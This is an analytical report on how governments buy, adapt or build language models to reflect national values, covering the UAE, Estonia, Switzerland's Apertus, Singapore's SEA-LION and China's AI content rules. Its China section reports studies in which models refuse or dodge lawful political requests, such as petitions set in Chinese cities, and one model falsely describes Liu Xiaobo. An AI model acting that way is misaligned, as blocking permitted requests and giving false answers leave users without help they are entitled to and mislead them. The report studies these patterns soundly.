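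The work is also relatively cheap. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT through post-training because retraining a model for each country would cost too much. A person familiar with the technique said that small changes can draw out a dialect already present in the pretraining data. Post-training also largely sets a model's values, so a government that pays only for this stage gets access to the training that matters most for its purpose.

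### Why the Emirates' own models were not enough

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released the open-weight model Falcon in 2023. Although Falcon was state-owned, its early versions were trained mostly on English and other European languages. An Arabic version followed in 2025. Jais, also from 2023, was designed for Arabic from the start. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that the third generation of Jais, developed by Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and G42's subsidiary Inception42, came out in October 2026. The platform can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries. Inception42 had also launched Siraj, an Arabic model for businesses and other organisations, in July 2026 (البيان, *«إنسبشن 42» تطلق نموذج «سراج» باللغة العربية*, 2026).

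The Emirates most likely turned to OpenAI anyway because, as Albergotti says, only the United States and China can build frontier models. A ministry that wants an assistant to draft legislation or analyse a budget needs general ability as well as good Arabic. That ability is hard to develop alone, as K2 Think shows. MBZUAI and G42 released this reasoning model in 2025, but it was built on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

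Local models had also not proved better at representing local opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the small Jais-2-8B predicted Arab respondents' answers worse than four general models did. Researchers at MBZUAI have since built a test of how well models understand and engage with Arab culture in 13 dialects. They found a marked gap in models' abilities, according to الإمارات اليوم's *من الإمارات.. أول معيار لاختبار فهم الذكاء الاصطناعي لـ 13 لهجة عربية* (2026). A model that understands what Arabs say may therefore still fall short in other ways. Jais 3 is newer than either test and may do better.

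Having both kinds of model still makes sense for the state. It can use its own when it needs full control and OpenAI's when it needs the most capable system, and it can fall back on its own models if OpenAI refuses a request or raises its prices.

### What the localisation rules allow

OpenAI published its rules for localisation on 6 February 2026, the same day as Semafor's report. The red lines in these rules cover every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic processes.

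Other promises, including the rule that localisation may change tone but not the balance of facts, apply to products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected reply must state what type of information is missing and why. Replies must also identify any added information.

Suppose a resident of Dubai asks ChatGPT whether the Emirates should allow political parties. Under these rules, the reply could be deferential in tone as long as it gave the facts that count against the official position. If Emirati law prohibited some of that material, ChatGPT could omit it but would have to tell her that it had left something out, though not what.

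A chatbot that followed the monarchy's line by changing the balance of facts would break the consumer rules, but those rules may not apply to it. Albergotti reports that residents will keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where the law restricts content, while the tuned version is for the government. The red lines might therefore be the only protection for a civil servant who uses the tuned version at work to ask about political parties. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the contract, would then judge whether a one-sided answer counts as manipulation.

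The allowance for local law is another weakness, because a government, unlike an ordinary business customer, can pass new laws. If it bans a certain kind of criticism, leaving that criticism out no longer breaks the rules, and OpenAI only has to disclose the omission.

The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec kept the red lines, and Mowshowitz judged the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The rule on the balance of facts therefore probably remains too, though the similarity is only indirect evidence. He also noted that the highest level of rules now puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws, which could give a government more leverage. The new default of following relevant social norms raises a similar problem in a country where people do not normally criticize the rulers in public.

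A written rule also gives less assurance if nobody has tested whether the model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Outsiders could check the consumer version by asking the same political questions from Abu Dhabi and from abroad and comparing the replies, but they could not do this with a version available only to officials.

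### A government's values and its residents' values

A model that perfectly matched the Emirati government's preferences might still suit most of the country's residents poorly. By most estimates, close to nine in ten residents are foreign nationals, and Indians alone outnumber Emirati citizens. Many residents use English, Hindi, Malayalam or Urdu in daily life, so fluency in the Emirati dialect would help them little.

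A housekeeper from Manila might ask for advice because her employer keeps cancelling her day off. A reply fitted to the employer's view of a household might stress patience and loyalty, while one fitted to the housekeeper's values might begin with her legal rights, or with what her family at home would lose if she were dismissed. Both replies could avoid misstating or hiding facts, so OpenAI's rule on balance would not determine which one to give.

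The size of the foreign population also makes "the country's values" ambiguous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one resident in ten is a citizen, and that 80% of citizens but 40% of foreigners support some policy. Support among all residents is then 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44%. A model whose answers favored the policy would match the majority view among citizens but not among all residents. The government's position could differ from both, because citizens cannot vote it out.

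Surveys do not establish how large these differences are. The latest completed round of the World Values Survey did not cover the Emirates, so researchers cannot compare a model's answers with those of residents, as they do for Jordan or Egypt. The Arab Youth Survey covers the Emirates but interviews only young Arab nationals. Researchers could make a rough estimate by combining World Values Survey results from India, Pakistan, Egypt and the other countries that residents come from, but migrants may differ from those who stayed at home. A survey inside the Emirates would have to overcome people's caution about criticising the authorities.

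The investment rule counts a sponsor's money regardless of what the sponsor wants done with it. A subsidy meant to benefit the Manila housekeeper would help pay for adaptation just as much as one meant to make a chatbot more obedient. The Emirates may therefore be among the first places to get a specially tuned model without its residents being among the first populations to get a value-aligned one.

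### Estonia's ChatGPT for students

In Estonia, the buyer is AI Leap, a school programme that a foundation runs as a partnership between the state and private companies. It gave nearly 20,000 tenth- and eleventh-grade students free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. OpenAI says the localised version includes Estonia's curriculum and teaching methods.

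If adapting ChatGPT for Estonian students cost a hypothetical $3 million, or about $150 per student, subscriptions alone might not cover it. But OpenAI also sells to education ministries elsewhere, and it can use a national trial as a demonstration for them. Some of the work on teaching methods would also be reusable in other countries, unlike the work on the Estonian language.

The programme deliberately chose to put learning ahead of convenience in at least one respect. *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes the student tool as a ChatGPT that asks questions. A student who requests the solution to an equation might instead get a question about the first step. Many teachers want this, though some students with a deadline the next day do not.

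The first year's results are weak evidence of whether it worked. PyTorchKR's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026) summarises a report that OpenAI published in November. Of 828 Estonian teachers surveyed, 794 used AI in their work, and the 723 who estimated their time savings put them at an average of 1.8 hours a week. The 182 people who rated the student application, ITI, gave it 3.07 out of 5. Its net promoter score was −27.5, meaning that the share of people unlikely to recommend it exceeded the share of enthusiasts by 27.5 percentage points. The low rating could reflect ITI's purpose as well as its quality, because a tool that answers questions with questions may annoy people for the same reason that teachers want it.

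The report gives no results on learning. OpenAI cautions that activated accounts, use and satisfaction are not evidence that students learned more. It sensibly recommends that governments require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse, although it could lose from such evaluations itself.

Use also varied greatly between schools. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers in five schools between February and April for Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026). In some of the schools, people did not know how to create an account or change a password. Five schools are too few to represent the country, but students who never log in do not benefit from localisation.

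AI Leap also commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to examine the programme's risks, and has published the analysis, which identifies 12. One is "value drift", in which an application controlled by a foreign provider conveys values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state. Another is that the application may not draw enough on Estonian teaching materials and culture. The working group interviewed people involved in the programme and studied its documents. It did not measure the values in the application's replies, so the analysis shows only that value drift is plausible.

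The analysis also shows why a small state has limited bargaining power. If the provider raises its prices, the application could strain the state budget, but one that Estonia built itself could be lower in quality and less secure. OpenAI would lose little revenue if Estonia left, but Estonia would have to replace a tool that its schools had built lessons around.

The Estonian analysis also defines value drift relative to the state's values. Estonia holds free elections, so its government has a better claim than the Emirati one to speak for its citizens. But roughly a quarter of its residents are native Russian speakers, and some of them disagree with the majority about history and language policy. A history tutor based on the national curriculum could suit the state but not some of its students' families. To find out whether it does, the programme would have to ask those families as well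 as its experts.

### What other companies sell as sovereignty

OpenAI is one of several American companies selling control over AI to governments. Meinhardt and colleagues compare its offer with those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The table below adds a last column to their comparison, showing what each offer would let a government do about the AI's values.

| Seller | What a government can buy | What it still depends on | Control over values |
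|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Complete computing centres, training software and open-weight models | Nvidia's chips and American export rules | High, if it can pay for data and training |
| Microsoft, Google, Amazon | Cloud computing with varying degrees of local control | The companies' technology and, in some cases, exposure to American law | Depends on the model it runs there |
| OpenAI | Localised access to ChatGPT, with local data storage | A closed model that it cannot inspect or modify | Limited by OpenAI's rules |

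Governments' sovereign AI projects reportedly account for about $30 billion, or 14%, of Nvidia's revenue, and by June 2026 the company had supplied or supported computing centres in 25 countries. Nvidia, which also makes its own models and software, has a reason to encourage every country to train a model, because training uses its chips.

These companies mostly sell control over where the computing happens and who can read the data. In France, for example, local companies operate clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology, partly to keep French data out of reach of American courts. That protects a hospital's records but does not change the advice a model gives. ADNOC's new system will run on computers inside the Emirates, but unless OpenAI also tunes the model, its default values will be the same as in Texas.

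Owning the computers doesn't guarantee supply either. American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain on its own initiative. Meinhardt and colleagues recommend that governments widen their choice of suppliers without giving up access to frontier models, for example by using open-source AI. A government that wants to set a model's values itself, rather than negotiate them with a supplier, needs a model whose parameters it can change. It can adapt an existing model or pay for a public one, as Switzerland and Singapore have done.

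## Public models in Switzerland and Singapore

A government that wants a public model can train one from scratch or adapt someone else's. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Of the 41 projects launched in the first half of 2026, 80% were for computing infrastructure such as data centres, and only 5%, about two projects, were for data.

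About 40% of the projects that produce models train them from scratch. Most of the others that disclose their method adapt a foreign open-weight model. Three-fifths of these base models are American, and Meta's Llama is the most common. Switzerland trained its model, Apertus, from scratch, while Singapore now adapts foreign models for its SEA-LION family. Both teams describe their training in enough detail to show where values could enter.

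### How Switzerland trained Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Unlike most open-weight developers, the team published its training data and code along with the weights. EPFL's announcement, *Apertus*, reports an investment of more than 10 million processor hours on a public supercomputer, which also supported research on other models. The board that oversees the two universities helped fund the work, as did partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom. The announcement gives no total in francs. At a hypothetical $3 an hour, 10 million hours of computing would be worth $30 million, or a little over $3 per Swiss resident.

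*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes pretraining on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. The team excluded websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, and applied the blocks in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web too. It also removed personal data and toxic text, and hid some tokens during training so that the model would not learn to reproduce passages word for word.

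These rules probably reduce the model's performance somewhat. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The rules also affect whose views the model learns, because newspapers that opt out are excluded from the training data even if many Swiss people read them.

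Only 1.3% of the 4.18 million examples used in Apertus's supervised fine-tuning were specific to Switzerland. Of these, 46,170 concerned Romansh, the smallest of the four national languages, 6,179 concerned Swiss German dialects, and 226 concerned the team's written principles. About 7% of all the examples came from WildChat, a collection of conversations. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, training on WildChat quickly changed a small model's stance on immigration, so it may have shaped Apertus's values more than the Swiss examples did.

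### The Swiss AI Charter

The team made its main attempt to give Apertus Swiss values in the next stage of post-training. It wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. The articles' topics include preventing harm, supporting fair group decisions and handling conflicts between values openly.

The Charter governed only part of the training. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, first separated ideologically controversial questions from ordinary ones. After some additions, there were 72,698 controversial questions and 380,537 ordinary ones. Llama and Qwen models wrote candidate answers, as did Apertus itself. For ordinary questions, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scored the answers, and this reward model was a version of Llama. For controversial questions,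 Qwen3-32B received the Charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The training then compared each answer with ten that Apertus had written to the same question:

reward = number of Apertus's ten answers that scored no higher ÷ 10.

Suppose Apertus is asked whether Switzerland should allow more immigration. An answer that scored at least as high as all ten would earn a reward of 1, and training would make Apertus more likely to answer that way. An answer that scored at least as high as only two would earn 0.2, and training would make Apertus less likely to give it.

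Hernández-Cano and colleagues asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Leaving out neutral replies, 97.3% agreed on average, and no article fell below 92.6%. This is good evidence that the residents found the principles acceptable, but not that the principles are distinctively Swiss. The team surveyed nobody abroad, and people almost anywhere would probably agree that a chatbot should prevent harm. When residents ranked the articles by importance, the one on collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss, came near the bottom.

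There is less evidence that the judge applied the Charter as Swiss people would. To check its ratings, the team had Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the judge's scores fell too. A judge could pass this test by recognising bad answers, even if it didn't apply a Swiss idea of neutrality.

The Charter was probably never applied to many personal questions. The sorting step was meant to select questions whose answers depend on ideology, but it matched human labels only 73% of the time. If it classified a question about turning down a job abroad to care for a parent as ordinary, the Llama-based reward model ranked the advice instead.

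### What Apertus is good for

On a test of knowledge about Switzerland, the larger version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, scored 67.2%. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a free American model of the same size, scored 74.3%, and Google's much smaller Gemma-3-27B scored 71.0%. But Apertus beat Llama at translating between German and all six written varieties of Romansh, an area where commercial developers have the least reason to invest.

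The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that human evaluators found no critical failures in the smaller model's translations between Swiss language pairs. The larger model's score on one very hard translation test fell from 1.21% to 0.66%, and the team now considers that model better suited to tasks centred on English. Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026) reports that Apertus has made clear progress in Romansh, partly thanks to a translation system from the language's umbrella organisation.

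The Italian-speaking canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate confidential documents. Its employees may use online services such as DeepL, but they sometimes have to remove personal details by hand first. The company Artificialy fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model for the canton, which runs it on its own computers. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, about 100 employees were to test it first.

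In the company's own tests, fine-tuning raised Apertus's score from 90% to 94%, compared with 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. CNAS presents this as a national model beating an American one. But Apertus trailed Llama Scout before the fine-tuning, and the company gives no score for a fine-tuned Llama, so the tuning may explain the whole advantage. Ticino gained confidentiality and a model whose training data it could inspect. Neither benefit has much to do with value alignment, since a translator should render a document faithfully whatever its own values.

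People have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its community lead knows of only about 70 deployments outside the project. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering residents' questions, has not yet used it for clients. A model with few users can do little to improve how well AI fits a population. More users would also give the team more human feedback. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a Swiss privacy company, will share feedback volunteered by users of its AI assistant. But Proton has customers in many countries, so the feedback will not be purely Swiss.

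### How Singapore adapts other people's models

AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION. It trained the first versions from scratch in 2023. That December, Singapore's government announced a S$70 million programme for regional language models that would build on this work.

AI Singapore then turned to foreign base models. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3, which is based on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The team continued pretraining these models on 200 billion tokens, 55% in Southeast Asian languages, 25% in English and 20% in computer code. The English text helped preserve the models' existing knowledge. On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test for the region's languages, the Gemma-based version scored 69.35, compared with 55.33 for Google's own chat version of Gemma 2.

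Later versions started from other models. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists variants of version 4 built on Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and AI Singapore also adapted Apertus. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that the team chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the September 2026 release, which is built on Nemotron 3 from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

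| | Apertus, 2025 | SEA-LION-v4.8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 |
| Text used in pretraining | 15 trillion tokens | 34 billion or 150 billion extra tokens, depending on the model |
| Processor hours | Over 10 million, shared with other research | About 13,000 for two models |
| Outside models that guided post-training | Llama and Qwen | A larger Nemotron model |

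The 13,000 hours are the number of processors multiplied by the running time for each stage, and would cost about $40,000 at the same hypothetical $3 an hour. This leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and what Nvidia spent on the original models. Even so, it shows how much developers can save by adapting an existing model.

The larger model improved from 49.3 to 63.4 on SEA-HELM. Its Tamil score rose from 21.8 to 56.4 and its Burmese score from 5.0 to 31.4. The smaller model gained about five points but still scored zero on Burmese culture.

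The new base uses Nvidia's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's earlier one did. The model therefore costs more to use in these languages, as commercial models do in Maltese. AI Singapore kept the tokeniser because replacing it would have meant altering parts of the trained model.

People from the region contribute most visibly to the tests. Native speakers help plan SEA-HELM and write its questions. One part, KALAHI, describes situations that people in the Philippines plausibly face, and the model must suggest a culturally appropriate response. Another model grades the response against criteria written for that situation. This comes closer to measuring value alignment than a quiz about festivals. The larger model's cultural score in Filipino, which includes KALAHI, rose from 53.1 to 71.7.

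Models wrote much more of SEA-LION's training material than people did. For version 3, Gemma and Qwen generated 5 million examples in Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers wrote a separate collection. For the Nemotron version, the model being trained wrote an answer, and a much larger Nemotron model provided its preferences for each token. Native speakers can use the tests to detect a poor answer, but Nvidia's model had more influence on SEA-LION's answers.

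### Why Singapore pays for its neighbours' languages

Singapore has about six million people and four official languages: English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Version 3 of SEA-LION supports all four and seven others, including Thai, Vietnamese and Burmese. AI Singapore's papers justify this coverage on the grounds that existing models serve the region poorly, but that doesn't explain why Singapore in particular should pay for it.

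The investment rule may partly explain why Singapore builds models for its neighbours' languages. Adding a language to a model already in development costs much less than starting a new project, and Indonesian is so close to Malay that work on one helps the other. Singapore's banks and technology companies sell across the region and can use the models there, which gives the state a return that a model for its own residents would not. The state also gains trained researchers and some influence over which technology its neighbours adopt.

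Singapore's SEA-LION models are free, so neighbouring countries benefit without paying. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built a national model, Sahabat-AI, on SEA-LION's versions of Llama and Gemma. A government can see this as part of the project's purpose, even though a private developer would see it as lost revenue. But the neighbouring countries have little say in the project's priorities. The continued pretraining for SEA-LION-v4.8 included no dedicated Filipino text, although the Philippines has about twenty times as many people as Singapore.

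### Whether a national model has national values

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives evidence that some of a base model's values survive further training, so it matters whose model a government adapts. The researchers used each of ten leading reward models to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible reply, then looked at which words scored highest and lowest. Reward models built on Llama tended to give higher scores to words associated with agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about ties to other people. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from different bases on the same data.

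A bias of this kind could affect the advice about ageing parents, with one model favouring the job abroad and another the family. But the experiment tested reward models, which score answers rather than write them. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. The two results are compatible if later training changes a model's values only on the subjects it covers and leaves inherited biases in place elsewhere.

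SEA-LION can inherit values from other models at several stages. It starts from a foreign model and learns from a foreign teacher model. At the end of post-training, AI Singapore also merges its parameters with those of one of Nvidia's finished models. Because AI Singapore has used bases from several companies, two models called SEA-LION may have different default values even if both learned from the same regional examples.

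Training a model from scratch, as Apertus's developers did, gives a country control over the pretraining data, but foreign values can still enter later. The developers used a Llama-based reward model and answers from Llama and Qwen, and Liu and colleagues found that a model can pick up leanings from another model's outputs.

Neither team's published benchmarks compare the model's opinions with those of the population it serves. The Apertus benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, safety and bias, and KALAHI covers everyday situations in one country. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) offers a way to test a Swiss model. It put questions from Smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates, to 66 models, and asked models about Swiss referendums. Switching between German and French changed the models' answers, but the changes did not correspond to voting differences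 between German- and French-speaking cantons. The correlation was −0.23 across 48 data points, too few to rule out a modest link. The same test on Apertus would show whether the Charter brought it closer to Swiss voters than Llama or Qwen are.

Switzerland may have had less to gain from such alignment, because models' default values already resemble those of rich Western countries. Those defaults probably fit Southeast Asian users less well. Values also differ within Southeast Asia. An Indonesian Muslim who asks about borrowing money for a sister's wedding may want the reply to raise the religious objection to interest, while a Thai Buddhist probably would not. A model could do well on average across the region and still answer one of them badly.

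### Building a model or buying access

Many governments could give their people better AI sooner by securing access to frontier models than by building their own. CNAS considers it unrealistic for most countries to build a competitive model from scratch. About two-thirds of the from-scratch models in its index have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. A weaker model may give people worse help with an illness or a contract, and they may use ChatGPT instead. Building a model also takes resources from other work. Apertus uses a significant share of the public computing available for Swiss AI research, and its community lead acknowledges that this is debated.

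However, access can end, and CNAS reports that more countries are training their own models because they fear being cut off. The number of models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year.

Countries that adapt open-weight models are less exposed, because nobody can take back a model they have already downloaded. But they need newer models to keep up. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release and that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach. SEA-LION's changes of base model suggest a capable team can switch suppliers as long as some developers still publish their models.

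Building a public model also trains people who can judge commercial ones. SATW's *Compliant by design* argues that Apertus gives students a rare chance to work on a modern model. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich says in CSCS (2026) that the project aims to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models. A public body can also use both kinds of model, as Ticino does with its own model for confidential documents and commercial services for others.

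The risk of losing access is a good reason to keep a fallback and people who can maintain it. It is a weaker reason to expect better value alignment, which depends more on whose judgements are used in post-training. Martin Jaggi, one of Apertus's leaders, told ti&m that commercial providers should not decide alone how AI aligns with human values, and that AI should reflect the perspectives of more of the population. Preference data from those people would be useful whether a government builds a model or buys one, because Swiss or Thai judgements about good answers could help train Apertus, a new version of SEA-LION or a commercial model.

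Kayser-Bril (2026), in *Large language models as attributes of statehood*, reports that some small states already fund language resources, with Estonia spending nearly €1 million a year and Lithuania almost €10 million. But dictionaries and collections of text do not record which advice people prefer, and only one in five of the governments in the CNAS index supports a project with any explicit data component. Without data on these preferences, a national project depends more heavily on the judgements already in its base model. Those base models are increasingly Chinese, and CNAS finds that projects in five countries, including Singapore, are built on Qwen.

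## China's regulated values and open-weight models

A government that builds its national model on Qwen is relying on the work of Alibaba, which must follow China's rules on what AI may produce. The basic rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect in August 2023. Article 4, in China Law Translate's English version, requires AI services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism and content "harming the nation's image". It also requires respect for "social mores, ethics, and morality" and measures against discrimination by traits such as faith, sex and age.

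Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. The think tank CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. If a service produces illegal content, its provider must stop the output, correct the model through further training and report the matter. The rules cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a Ugandan developer who downloads Qwen for use in Uganda.

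### How a model passes the tests

A national standard that set numerical thresholds for these duties took effect in November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires developers to sample each source of training data and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Testers later ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Eight of the risks concern the core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement and defamation.

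Testers also ask the model at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. To pass, it must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything about Chinese politics.

Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the companies that helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. The authorities do enforce some content rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign between April and July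 2025 in which the internet regulator had companies change their systems. Baichuan, for example, stopped using questionable data sources.

The law mentions social mores, but none of the 31 risks concerns whether everyday advice fits what Chinese people value. A model could tell every user to put their career before their ageing parents and still pass.

Chinese rules in force since 15 July 2026 apply to AI companions and other services that offer continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), training data for these services must comply with the core socialist values. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, or make users so dependent that their real relationships suffer. The rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, so they don't cover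 most uses of a general chatbot.

### Refusals on sensitive subjects

Chinese models refuse political questions more often than American models. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each in most cases. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were false, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A user who knows nothing about Liu would notice if a model refused to answer, but wouldn't notice that this answer was false.

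Pan and Xu give three reasons to suspect that regulation caused the refusals. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be unexpected if Chinese models were just less capable. Each model refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins could also explain its fewer refusals. The study is observational, so it can't establish that the rules caused the refusals, and most of the models it tested date from 2023.

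A newer experiment changed only the place named in a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a criticism or organising a petition. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, making 216 prompts. The table shows how often models refused in English.

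| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but only pointed the user to official channels for the same petition in Chinese cities. General caution can't explain the difference, because only the city changed.

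The refusals restrict organising as well as criticism, even when the organising supports the government. Averaged over the three settings, the Chinese models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone, and 54% of requests to organise people in its support. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than about complaints. A user who wants to gather signatures for a government policy may therefore get no more help than a dissident.

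In Chinese, the difference between requests set in China and abroad shrank by about 42 percentage points. Part of the reason is that models dodged the request instead of refusing it in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% in English. A test that counts only outright refusals would therefore make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

American models also treat China differently, as the table shows, and the pattern extends to other countries with restrictive speech laws. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models, nearly all of them American. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism aimed at restrictive countries and 14% of those aimed at freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five protest flyers requested about Donald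 Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping, although the testers were in Australia, where flyers about either leader are legal. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests.

### Everyday values

On moral questions that have little to do with the Chinese state, the two groups of models are much closer. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models, 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority, and the researchers had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people. The other has 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or bribery can be justified, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

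They compared a person's pattern of answers with a model's by computing

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ is how far the person's rating of item i lies above or below her own average rating, and bᵢ is the same for the model. The result is 1 if the two rank and space the items identically, 0 if their patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Someone who gives high marks to everything can still match a model that gives low marks to everything, provided both rate the same items relatively highly.

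All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the similarity of their answers to those of Chinese respondents was about 0.30 lower than to those of Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese also narrowed the gap only slightly. Like Americans, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and they disapproved more strongly of corporal punishment. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

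The moral-concerns questionnaire gives weaker evidence, because the average Chinese answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The survey comparison separates the two populations better, but it left out five models, including Claude Opus 4 and one of DeepSeek's, that refused some questions. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, Luther and Brown used a different questionnaire and found the same American lean in DeepSeek's models. None of the 19 survey questions concerns care for ageing parents, so the evidence on that example is indirect.

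China has most of what should give a population value-aligned AI early: a huge market, plenty of text, strong developers and a government that legally requires models to reflect certain values. Yet Chinese people use models whose everyday judgements resemble Americans' more than their own. One likely reason is that developers work on what others check. Regulators check for forbidden content, and customers can compare prices and coding ability, but neither routinely compares a model's moral judgements with the public's.

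### Shared text and borrowed answers

Haslett and colleagues suggest three sources for the American lean, though Chinese developers publish too little about their training for anyone to measure how much each contributes. The first is English training text. Developers of large models need as much text as they can get, and about half of the text on the web is in English. Second, developers may train on American models' outputs. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did so, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. This would be a cheap way to improve a model, and experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues showed that a small model can pick up a larger one's leanings this way. The third possible source is training models to be harmless, a method American companies popularised. It rewards concern about hurting people, which the American respondents rated above every other moral concern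 and the Chinese respondents rated as average.

Shared training text also carries values from China into American models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) examines Chinese state media in training data. According to Osmonbekov, the researchers found more than three million such documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. When they asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. Those models are old, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer ones complete phrases from state media at higher rates.

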